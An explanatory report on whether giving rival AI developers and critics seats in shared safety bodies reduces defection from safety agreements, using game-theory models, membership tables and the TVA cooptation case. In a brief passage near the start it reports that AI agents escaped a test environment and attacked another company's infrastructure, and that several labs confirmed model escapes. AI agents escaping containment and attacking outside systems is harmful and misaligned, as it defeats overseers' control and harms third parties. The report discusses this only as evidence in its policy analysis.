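# Does including rival AI developers and critics in shared safety bodies reduce defection?

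## What are shared AI safety bodies, and what counts as defecting from one?

A shared AI safety body is an organisation or standing arrangement in which several AI developers, with or without outsiders, test models, set standards or oversee conduct. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Some arrangements are much looser, such as a short accord that six technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026. Most members are frontier developers, competing companies whose AI models are among the most capable of their time. It is an open question whether membership makes a company less likely to break the shared rules, and whether including the companies' critics helps.

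Suppose two developers each promise to run a month of safety tests before releasing a new model. If only one skips the tests, it reaches customers first and wins extra sales. It also benefits from its competitor's testing, which lowers the risk of an accident that would scare customers and legislators away from the whole industry. This is called free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising it yourself. If the competitor skips the tests, a developer that runs them will release second. Each developer therefore does better by skipping, whatever the other does. Yet if both skip, neither gains a lead and both face a higher risk of an accident than if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a common safety rule is an attempt to get out of it.

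Not everyone in the industry accepts that the dilemma exists. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse it, and according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he argued that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. If he is right, a developer that skips its tests mostly hurts itself, and common rules would add little.

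The disagreement depends on who is harmed by an accident. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents (models that work on their own through many steps) escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI bore some of the consequences, since it paused part of its training afterwards, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. But the attack was on another company. To the extent that accidents harm outsiders, a developer's private incentive to prevent them is weaker than Zuckerberg's argument requires.

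### Four ways to defect

Defection means acting against the shared rules while others follow them. A member can defect by secretly breaking the rules, leaving the body, weakening the rules from inside, or fighting them from outside.

A firm that breaches an agreement in secret remains a member. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier models. A member might find that its new model was unusually good at breaking into networks and keep quiet, because a warning would also reveal to competitors how far ahead it was. That would breach at least the spirit of the agreement, though the letter may allow it because sharing is voluntary. This example is hypothetical because a breach that outsiders can cite is no longer secret. In practice, the important factor is the detection lag, the time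 between a breach and the other members learning of it.

A member can defect openly by leaving. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, companies that join must commit to supporting it financially for at least three years. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, so if the term runs from the day of joining, either could leave in May 2027 without breaking its commitment. The harm would depend on what the company did next. If it kept testing as before, the other members would lose its money and participation, but little else.

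Weakening the rules from inside is harder to prove, because it looks like ordinary negotiation. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter *AI Central*, which is hostile to the large labs, accuses the six companies behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of doing this. It says they spent September 2026 demanding binding federal oversight and then signed a voluntary text weaker than anything they had asked for in public. The text does fall short of their demands, but their motive is much less clear. President Trump had pushed back on calls for new safety rules and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so a weak text may have been the most he would sign.

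A member can also defect by fighting a body's rules outside it. OpenAI belonged to the Forum while it opposed safety bills in California, a position it has since reversed, according to AI Central. This is close to defection at best, because the bills were never the Forum's own rules. A signatory of the Accord would clearly be defecting if it lobbied against a law containing the controls it had agreed to. Zuckerberg's objection to a proposed joint slowdown was not defection, because Meta had not agreed to one.

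### Rivals and critics

Here, a rival is a frontier developer that competes with other members for customers, staff or a technical lead. A critic is a civil-society group, independent researcher or evaluator that publicly judges frontier developers and has no frontier model to sell.

Only a rival can defect by racing ahead. A critic has nothing to release early and so doesn't face the temptation in the two-developer example. A critic can instead leave the body, attack it, or fall silent. If the critic leaves, the members lose some credibility. An attack can harm them more, particularly if the critic has seen confidential material. Silence doesn't harm the members and may suit them very well, but it harms the public, which had been relying on the critic to speak. Critics' departures and companies' breaches are therefore different kinds of events, and it would be a mistake to add them together.

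Critics matter mainly because they can change what rival developers get away with. An evaluator inside a lab may notice a skipped test in days when other members would have taken months, or may refuse to vouch for a company that wants its approval. The effect of including a rival should therefore be judged by the rival's own conduct, and the effect of including a critic mostly by the conduct of the member companies.

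Some people and firms are hard to classify as either rival developers or critics. Nvidia signed the Accord, but it is best known for selling chips to AI developers, so its interest in who wins the AI race differs from a developer's. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, Paul Christiano is a possible scientific adviser to a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and has also joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The board seat ties him to a company that sells AI models, so he would not count as a critic here, whatever he thinks of the industry. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is on the same reported list and would count as a critic.

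### How much a seat is worth

Inclusion means giving a rival or critic a formal place in the body, and places differ a good deal in what comes with them.

At a minimum, members of a shared safety body get information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum's founders gave it a mandate to build a channel between industry, civil society and government, but the companies that signed the 2025 agreement were its own members. A voice in discussions is a little more than information. Outside biosafety experts sit in the Forum's working groups and can argue about where a danger threshold should lie, but they do not sit on the board, which makes the decisions. All six board members listed in the annual report are executives of member companies, one from each.

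A veto would let its holder block an action, such as the release of a model that had failed a test. No critic has a veto in any of the existing arrangements in the table below.

Access to systems is separate from this scale. Amodei's proposal begins with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and safety work. He has groups like METR in mind to supply them. An embedded evaluator might read every training log and have no say in what the company does. A Forum board member has a say over common guidance but no right to inspect a competitor's systems. Elon Musk has suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release, which would give rivals access too.

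It also matters who can remove a participant from a safety body. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's AI safety proposals of November 2026 include independent monitors for labs. If such a proposal became law, labs would no longer decide whether to let the monitors in.

In a closed body, existing members choose who joins, and no outside critics hold seats with real powers. An inclusive body is open to every developer that meets stated terms, or gives outside critics a formal role. The Forum is closer to a closed body, though less closed than a private club because its membership terms are public. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models carry risks, and have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research, including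 third-party evaluations. But the terms don't guarantee membership to every company that meets them, and the requirement to show "clear intentions to contribute" leaves plenty of room for discretion.

### Who belongs to what

The table lists the main bodies and agreements as of December 2026. It leaves out the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil-society groups, because the discussion of critics' seats covers it.

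| Body or agreement | Who is in | Who is out | Do critics have a seat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI, Nvidia and all other developers | No; outside experts join working groups |
| US government review of frontier models (June 2026) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; Meta joined talks in August | No full public list | None named |
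| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft and others | No; each company hires an outside auditor |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All others so far | Undecided; METR's founder is a possible adviser |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Participants from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies | Unclear; organisers name neither Meta nor xAI | A voice in the discussions; no standing body |

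The Forum's membership is the most settled. Its executive director listed the same six companies in testimony to Congress in June (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). The news items in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, which runs into the summer of 2026, include no membership changes after Amazon and Meta joined.

Fortune (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the participants in the government review, which officials describe as a voluntary collaboration. The evidence that Meta attended the August talks is thin, since it comes from a blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). A predecessor to the scheme was the set of voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024 (The White House, 2024).

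The Accord still had the same six signatories in December, when the White House met them to set dates for carrying it out, though The Standard lists SpaceX where earlier reports listed xAI, Musk's AI company. More companies attended the September ceremony than signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were both there. Neither necessarily refused to sign, since they may never have been invited to.

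OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the standards body was being developed (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Unnamed people gave *The Information* its name and described a plan to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The founders have not said what enforcement powers it will have (Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026)).

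The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles convened in Scotland in September. Reports describe the companies' role differently. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling the companies signatories. The organisers' announcement, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), refers only to participants and says that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. The difference matters because a company that only took part in a conversation made no commitment it could defect from.

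Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every row of the table, while xAI definitely appears in only one. Researchers can use this unevenness for comparison.

### What would count as evidence

Inclusion lowers defection only if a company with a seat breaks the rules less than the same company would have broken them without one. Nobody can observe both. The tempting shortcut is to compare members with non-members, and it goes wrong in a way that a little algebra makes plain. Let M be the rate at which members break the rules, C the rate at which those same companies would have broken them outside, and N the rate among the companies that really are outside. Then:

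M − N = (M − C) + (C − N)

The first bracket is the effect of inclusion. The second is selection, the difference between the two groups of companies before anyone joined. In an invented example, members break one promise in ten and non-members break four in ten, but the members would have broken only two in ten had they stayed out. The gap between the groups is three promises in ten. Inclusion accounts for one of those three, and selection accounts for the other two because the members would have broken fewer promises than non-members even without joining.

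The Forum admits only companies that already have a safety record, so it may look more effective than it is. A body with weak rules may have the opposite problem, adverse selection. It attracts the firms that most need its good reputation and least deserve it, which makes the body look less effective than it is.

It is better to compare a company before and after it joined. A researcher could measure how Amazon and Meta changed after May 2024 and compare that with any change over the same period at the four founders, which were members throughout, and at xAI, which was not. This controls for permanent differences between the firms, but not for why Amazon and Meta joined when they did. Meta may have applied because it had already decided to take safety more seriously, in which case the improvement would have come anyway. Two companies are also a very small sample. Another option is to compare,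 within a single company, the promises that a shared body oversees with those the company made alone.

Adding critics to a safety body can make breach counts more misleading, because outsiders may discover a larger share of breaches. Suppose companies commit ten breaches a year and outsiders discover two. After a critic gets a seat, breaches fall to six, but outsiders now discover half of them. The public record would show a 50% increase, from two breaches to three, even though the actual number fell by 40%. According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had escaped from test environments. These disclosures alone don't show whether containment was getting worse or companies were becoming more candid.

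Weakening a rule from inside distorts the figures the other way, because a member can reach perfect compliance by getting the rule lowered. Full compliance with the Accord would not show that it had any effect if the companies would have done the same without signing. AI Central claims that every signatory already had the four layers of control the Accord calls for, but this looks too strong. In December the signatories were still agreeing to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, which suggests that at least some did not yet have both in the required form.

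The best evidence that a safety body's rules constrain its members would be a member following them against its commercial interest, such as by holding back a finished model while a competitor outside the body releases one. Even then, researchers would need to know what the company had planned to do before the rule applied, and companies seldom publish that.

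## Why would a rival keep a safety agreement once it has joined?

A company may keep a safety agreement for purely selfish reasons if it expects to face the same competitors for years. If it skips its tests now, the others can skip theirs later, and it may lose more from a long unsafe race than it earns from one early release. Game theorists study this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the two developers from the earlier example repeatedly choose between testing and skipping.

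### How repetition can hold an agreement together

In an invented example, two developers each earn a profit of 6 if both test in a round, which economists call the reward (R). If both skip testing, each earns 2, the punishment (P). If only one skips, it earns 10, the temptation (T), and the other earns nothing. In a single round, a developer always earns more by skipping, since it gets 10 instead of 6 if the other tests and 2 instead of nothing if the other skips.

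The rounds now continue with no fixed end. Each developer tests until the other skips a test, then skips in every later round. How well this threat works depends on the discount factor, d, which is what one unit of profit in the next round is worth today. At a d of 0.9, ten units next round are worth nine now. The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round.

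A developer that keeps the agreement earns 6 in every round, which is worth 6/(1 − d) in total. One that breaks it earns 10 at once and 2 in every later round. Keeping it is at least as good when:

6/(1 − d) ≥ 10 + 2d/(1 − d)

This rearranges to:

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5

A developer that values the next round at least half as much as this one has reason to keep its promise, even if nobody enforces it.

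That assumes the other developer notices a skipped test by the next round. If noticing takes L rounds, the cheating developer collects 10 in each of them, and the condition becomes d^L ≥ 0.5. With a lag of four rounds, d must be at least 0.84, because a developer tempted to cheat has to value a payoff four rounds away at least half as much as the same payoff now.

Outsiders also make the agreement harder to keep. For example, a third company that never joined might take customers from both members while they test, lowering R from 6 to 4. With T still at 10 and a lag of one round, the threshold is then (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75.

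| Situation | Lowest d at which members keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Others notice a breach after one round | 0.50 |
| Others notice after four rounds | 0.84 |
| An outsider takes business; one-round lag | 0.75 |
| An outsider takes business; four-round lag | 0.93 |
| A cheat earns nothing once caught (P = 0); one-round lag | 0.40 |

Membership can change some of these numbers. It can shorten the lag if it lets the other members or an outside evaluator see each company's testing. The main argument for including rivals is that admitting the outsider can bring R back up to 6, but this only works if the newcomer then keeps the rule. Membership can also lower P by cutting a cheat off from things the members share. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can refuse cover or make it conditional on safety practices, so they could do something similar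 from outside. The market mostly sets T, unless the body can impose fines. Membership has little effect on d, which depends on a company's investors and on how long it thinks the race will last.

A high d doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each developer expects the other to skip, both skip forever, and neither can do better by changing course alone. Repetition makes an agreement possible, but each developer must also expect the other to keep it.

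### How much trust does it take?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, compare a company's expected value from cooperating with its expected value from defecting. Both depend on p, the probability the company assigns to its competitor cooperating. A company has more reason to cooperate if it trusts its competitor more (a higher p), expects more from mutual cooperation, would lose less by cooperating alone, would gain less by exploiting a competitor that cooperates, or would fare worse under mutual defection.

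Their comparison shows how much trust the repeated game needs. Take a developer choosing between two policies, testing until the other skips and always skipping. At a d of 0.75, testing averages 6 a round against another tester and 1.5 against a company that always skips. Skipping averages 4 and 2. Testing is the better bet if:

6p + 1.5(1 − p) > 4p + 2(1 − p)

That holds whenever p is above 0.2. If d is 0.6, the developer must be more than 50% confident that the competitor will test. If d is below 0.5, no level of confidence is enough, and being certain that the competitor will test only makes cheating safer.

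A seat could therefore matter even if it changed none of the payoffs. Regular meetings between safety staff might raise p from 0.1 to 0.3, which would be enough to start cooperation between patient companies but not between companies that care little about the next round. Askell and colleagues also warn that a company that visibly trusts its competitor less gives the competitor reason to trust it less in return. A body in which one member openly expects the others to cheat could be worse than having no body at all.

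### Why a lab might prefer to be outside

A member can also leave openly and free-ride on those that stay. Economists have a standard test of whether a group survives this, which Claude d'Aspremont and co-authors developed for price cartels in 1983 and Scott Barrett applied to environmental treaties in 1994.

In a simple example with six labs, each lab that restrains itself gives every lab, including itself, a benefit of 1, because an accident that would hurt the whole industry becomes less likely. Restraint costs that lab 2.5 in lost business. A lab that restrained itself alone would lose 1.5, so none does. Members of a coalition decide together, and if all k of them restrain themselves, each gets k − 2.5. Restraint is therefore worthwhile for a coalition of three or more, and a smaller coalition abandons it.

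| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (no restraint) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.5 | (none) | 5 |

With six labs, a coalition practises restraint and holds together only if it has exactly three members. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop restraining themselves and every lab gets nothing, so each member stays to keep its payoff of 0.5. None of the three outsiders wants to join, since joining would cut its payoff from 3 to 1.5. In a coalition of four or more, a member knows the others will continue without it, so it leaves. Full restraint would give each of the six labs 3.5, raising the total from 10.5 to 21, but any one of them could then get 5 by leaving.

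A lab that leaves a coalition that will survive always gains c − b, or 1.5 here. It avoids the 2.5 it loses through restraint (c) and gives up the benefit of 1 that its own restraint gave it (b). A seat on a board or a name on a list of members changes neither amount, so it does not by itself change the incentive to leave.

Inviting more labs doesn't change it either. With twelve labs and the same b and c, the stable coalition still has three members. If each lab also accounts for a smaller share of the industry's risk, so that b falls to 0.5, the gain from leaving rises to 2.

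An excludable benefit, something of value that only members in good standing receive, would keep all six in. If it is worth at least 1.5 to each, a member of the full coalition gets at least 5 and no longer gains by leaving. The lower chance of an industry-wide accident can't serve this purpose, because outsiders benefit from it too.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists forms of collaboration that might give members a reason to stay, including joint testing, reports of safety incidents and pooled computing power, though he warns that fear of antitrust action may deter labs from them. Some would work better as rewards than others. Members may not carry out a threat to stop telling a departed lab about weaknesses that affect every frontier model, because they would suffer too if that lab then had an accident. Withholding computing power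 would harm them much less, but a company with its own large data centres may not need it.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a scheme based on this kind of reward. A broker would arrange deals in which labs share computing power, data and intellectual property, and a lab that tried to bypass the broker would risk exclusion from later deals. Because sharing also makes labs faster, the scheme charges a fee on each deal, set so that the money collected covers the extra risk of catastrophe that the cooperation creates. A "Pigouvian" charge is one equal to the harm an activity does to others. The scheme depends on two assumptions, that sharing is worth much more than the fee and that direct deals between labs are expensive to negotiate and verify. If labs could deal directly at little expense, the threat of exclusion would not deter them from bypassing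 the broker.

### How large is the temptation for AI labs?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how strong the incentive is, whereas invented payoffs only show how it works. In the paper's scenario, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI models more capable. The sooner a lab develops AI that surpasses human scientists, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize, but speed raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three.

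Gan then asks how much another month of delay must reduce the risk before a lab will accept it. A racing lab requires a reduction 33 times as large as the three labs would if they set a single pace together. This is because it counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, and because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize and raises the others'. In the baseline case, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

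These figures are not forecasts, since the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half of their computing power on research. The comparisons between cases are more informative. A limit on only one lab brings the industry just part of the safety that the same limit on every lab would bring, and the other labs may even speed up. In Gan's formula, rivals slow down in response to a small amount of restraint only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs. That threshold is three times with three labs and 24 times with six.

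Safety rules that don't limit the pace of AI development achieve less than they appear to. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise the share they spend on research from 50% to 75% by diverting computing power from customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. The White House Accord provides for controls and audits but sets no limit on pace, so a company could comply fully and still race harder than before.

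Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But each lab in the model picks one research share for the whole period, so nobody can punish cheating later, which is what sustained cooperation in the repeated game. Given its assumptions, the model measures the incentive to cheat well enough, but it can't show that every agreement would fail.

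### Where AI strains the theory

In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that repetition won't sustain cooperation on AI, because that would require patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe perfectly. Requiring perfect observation is too strict, since patient companies in the example above can cooperate despite a lag of four rounds, but the need for endless repetition is a more serious problem.

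If both developers know that round ten is the last, both skip in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. They then have nothing to lose by skipping in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start. In practice nobody knows when the race will end, or whether it will, and the risk of an ending lowers d. Suppose a company discounts each round by 5% for impatience and sees some chance in every round that a competitor wins for good. With the original payoffs and a one-round lag, it keeps the agreement unless that chance exceeds 47%. With a four-round lag the limit is 11%, or 2% if an outsider is also taking business.

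In 2019 Askell and colleagues thought the case for a definite finish line was speculative, and that developers might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They added that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious competitor that comes close to building general AI first. Such a promise is hardest to keep in the last round, when a developer would lose the least by breaking it.

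The payoff from cheating, T, is higher when the winner takes most of the market. If T were 50 instead of 10, the threshold in the repeated game would rise from 0.5 to 0.92. Gan's calibration is similarly sensitive to the advantage that each month of lead brings. In the baseline, a lab one year ahead of two equal competitors has a 55% chance of winning the prize, and labs use 50% of their computing power for research. If the advantage is halved, they use only 8% for research, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%. If it is doubled, they put all the computing power they can into research.

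*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a shared catastrophe does not restrain a company that could win everything. A lab that waits while a competitor builds a dangerous system faces the same catastrophe as if it had built the system itself. The catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the lab's choice, which depends only on the fear of coming second. This argument is right if the competitor will go ahead regardless and its system would be equally dangerous, but it fails if the competitor would also wait, which is the situation an agreement tries to create.

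In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms would both hold back without a government making them. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a standstill to a maximum. A safety line, representing progress in safety research and institutional readiness, moves forward at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is no danger while both firms stay behind the line, but once either passes it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race, or they can "pace", moving forward together with the line.

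The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which the model represents with a single hazard number. With the values in one of the paper's illustrations, the important cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, so no promise to pace will last. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its competitor never does. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can persist, and both firms would prefer to pace. An agreement matters most in this range. In the model's terms, Zuckerberg's view that labs already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace would mean that the hazard to the firms themselves is near the top of the scale.

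Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when firms hide their progress until they release a model, as they often do. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the lag before competitors detect a speed-up is short enough. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead during the lag and keeps it after its competitor finds out and starts racing. If the hazard is constant beyond the safety line, their formula allows a lag about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, so members that fear an accident less need faster detection. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten or remove the lag by tracking models before release.

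Members may see what a company did and still disagree about whether it broke the rules. Askell and colleagues note that a vague agreement does not define a clear violation for others to respond to, and that a company may underinvest in safety without meaning to defect. If its competitors respond to an honest mistake by racing, they destroy an agreement that everyone wanted to keep, but if they forgive too readily, deliberate cheats will claim to have made mistakes.

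Companies also disagree about the risk, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know it. Suppose one firm estimates the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, with the same cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The sceptical firm races because it expects to do better by racing whatever the other firm does. The cautious firm would have paced with a willing partner, but against a competitor that always races, its best reply is to race too, even at 0.9. Including the sceptic in a safety body helps only if the sceptic raises its estimate of the danger or the body offers it something else it wants.

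### Can members know too much about one another?

So far, more information has made agreements easier to keep. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model with the opposite result, in which several teams race only once and have no agreement between them.

Each of n teams receives a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides the race, and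 a team gains little advantage by reducing safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the probability of disaster is 25%.

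If each team knows its own capability but not the others', strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks. The winner is then dangerous only if it is weak, which can happen only if every team in the race was weak.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the capability gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up would have to lower its own to s − Δ to overtake, and its expected payoff would also be s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to that level and the runner-up gives up. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. A smaller gap means a lower safety level, so the danger is greatest when two teams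 are evenly matched and know it.

Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Full information is usually the worst case, but in the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters little, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own. Lower enmity cuts the risk under full information from 42% to 23% in otherwise identical races. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. If membership made rivals less hostile, it could make even a race without rules safer,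 but enmity is an input to the model, which doesn't show that meetings would lower it.

The 2013 race model conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's model less than it seems to. Teams in the 2013 model have no promise to check and no later round in which to punish anyone, so they can use knowledge of their competitors only to work out how much safety they can give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have a promise to check, and what they learn about each other lets them respond to a breach. Sharing information about capabilities is therefore most dangerous before rivals have agreed on any limits.

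Sharing the research itself has a different effect. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and labs slow to the pace a common rule would have set. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some of their work private, which brings back part of the contest. Gan's model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would see the published findings.

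A shared body can choose, to some extent, what information its members share. Warnings under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement can reveal a company's lead. An embedded evaluator could instead confirm that a company had run its tests without disclosing the scores. This would work for a rule about testing, but it would be harder for a rule about speed because the other members would want to know how capable the model had become.

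## Does a seat at the table bind the person who takes it?

Joining a safety body can change what a company gains or loses by breaking a rule. It might also change how people behave even if those gains and losses stay the same. An executive who helped write a rule may be less willing to break it, and a critic who meets executives every month may be less willing to attack them in public. Sociologists call the effect on critics cooptation, which means bringing opponents into an organisation's decision-making to remove the threat they pose.

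### How the Tennessee Valley Authority handled its opponents

The classic study of cooptation is the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. The agency had potential enemies in the valley, among them the state agricultural colleges and the Farm Bureau, which mainly represented better-off farmers. The TVA's leaders chose to work through local institutions, and they described this as democracy at the grass roots.

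Ordinary farmers got a public role with little power, which Selznick called formal cooptation. They formed local associations to buy and handle the TVA's fertiliser, and by 1949 they served 115 of the valley's 125 counties. The associations made the programme look local and did some of its work, but Selznick found that county agents who worked for the colleges largely ran them.

The TVA gave the colleges real power without advertising it, an arrangement Selznick called informal cooptation. It handed them most of its farm programme and paid for staff to run it. One of the TVA's three directors, Harcourt Morgan, had been president of the University of Tennessee, which housed one of the colleges. In exchange for sharing power, the TVA gained allies who could defend it in Washington.

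The TVA also changed its own policy. It had planned to keep a wide belt of public land around its reservoirs, but its agricultural staff shared the colleges' dislike of public ownership, and the agency cut its purchases to little more than it needed for the reservoirs themselves. It came to side with the colleges and the Farm Bureau against other federal agencies, including the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor tenant farmers.

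So the colleges had no reason to defect, because the TVA had moved towards their position. In a safety body, a similar shift would count as weakening the rules from inside. A developer so large that the rules mean little without it can ask for a softer rule as a condition of joining. A small research group has no such leverage. It is more likely to end up like the fertiliser associations, lending its name to a programme that somebody else runs.

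The TVA is a single case, and Selznick's reading of it is disputed. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the agency's early years, emphasises New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". If the colleges were strong enough to win those conflicts, they might have changed the TVA's policy without any role in its programme, so it is hard to say how much having a seat contributed.

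### What might hold a member to the rules

A member that votes for a rule shares the blame if the rule fails, which gives it a reason to make the rule work but also to hide failures. Critics are in a worse position. An outside expert on an advisory panel may have no power to stop a release, yet after an accident journalists will ask why the panel let it happen, and the expert will then have a reason to defend the panel's record.

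Confidential information also constrains critics more than companies. An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement and reads a lab's incident reports can no longer say everything it knows. It may hesitate to publish even facts it could have found independently, since it might have to prove where it found them. A rival developer is less constrained because it can use what it learns about a competitor without disclosing it, for instance by moving its own release date.

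A large developer would lose shared warnings and some good publicity if it were expelled, while a small evaluator might lose its access to models and, with it, most of its work. The threat of expulsion is therefore strongest against the evaluator, the participant whose independence the public needs most.

Personal ties are harder to assess. Safety researchers from competing labs who meet every month may come to trust one another, and a researcher might be quicker to warn a friend at another lab than a stranger. But the people who attend the meetings rarely set release dates, and when they change jobs, their company's promise remains in place without the friendships that supported it.

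Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains how attachment to an organisation can make a critic either more or less effective. A dissatisfied member can leave ("exit") or stay and press for change ("voice"). Members who can leave easily may not bother to complain, and loyalty keeps them there long enough to try. But voice also depends on the possibility of exit, because leaders can safely ignore a member who will never leave.

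Hirschman argued that people who leave an organisation whose conduct affects everyone don't escape what it does next. Parents who take their child out of a bad state school, for example, still have to live among the people it educates. A member may therefore stay for fear that the organisation will get worse without them, and the worse they expect it to become, the harder it is to resign. Hirschman also discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues had come to treat them as the official doubters, and so could predict and discount their objections.

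A critic of AI labs could fall into the same trap, since resigning from a lab's safety panel gives no protection from the lab's models. A rival developer has much more freedom, because it can leave, keep building, and compete with the members that stayed. The other members therefore have to listen to it, but the same freedom makes the rules hard to enforce against it.

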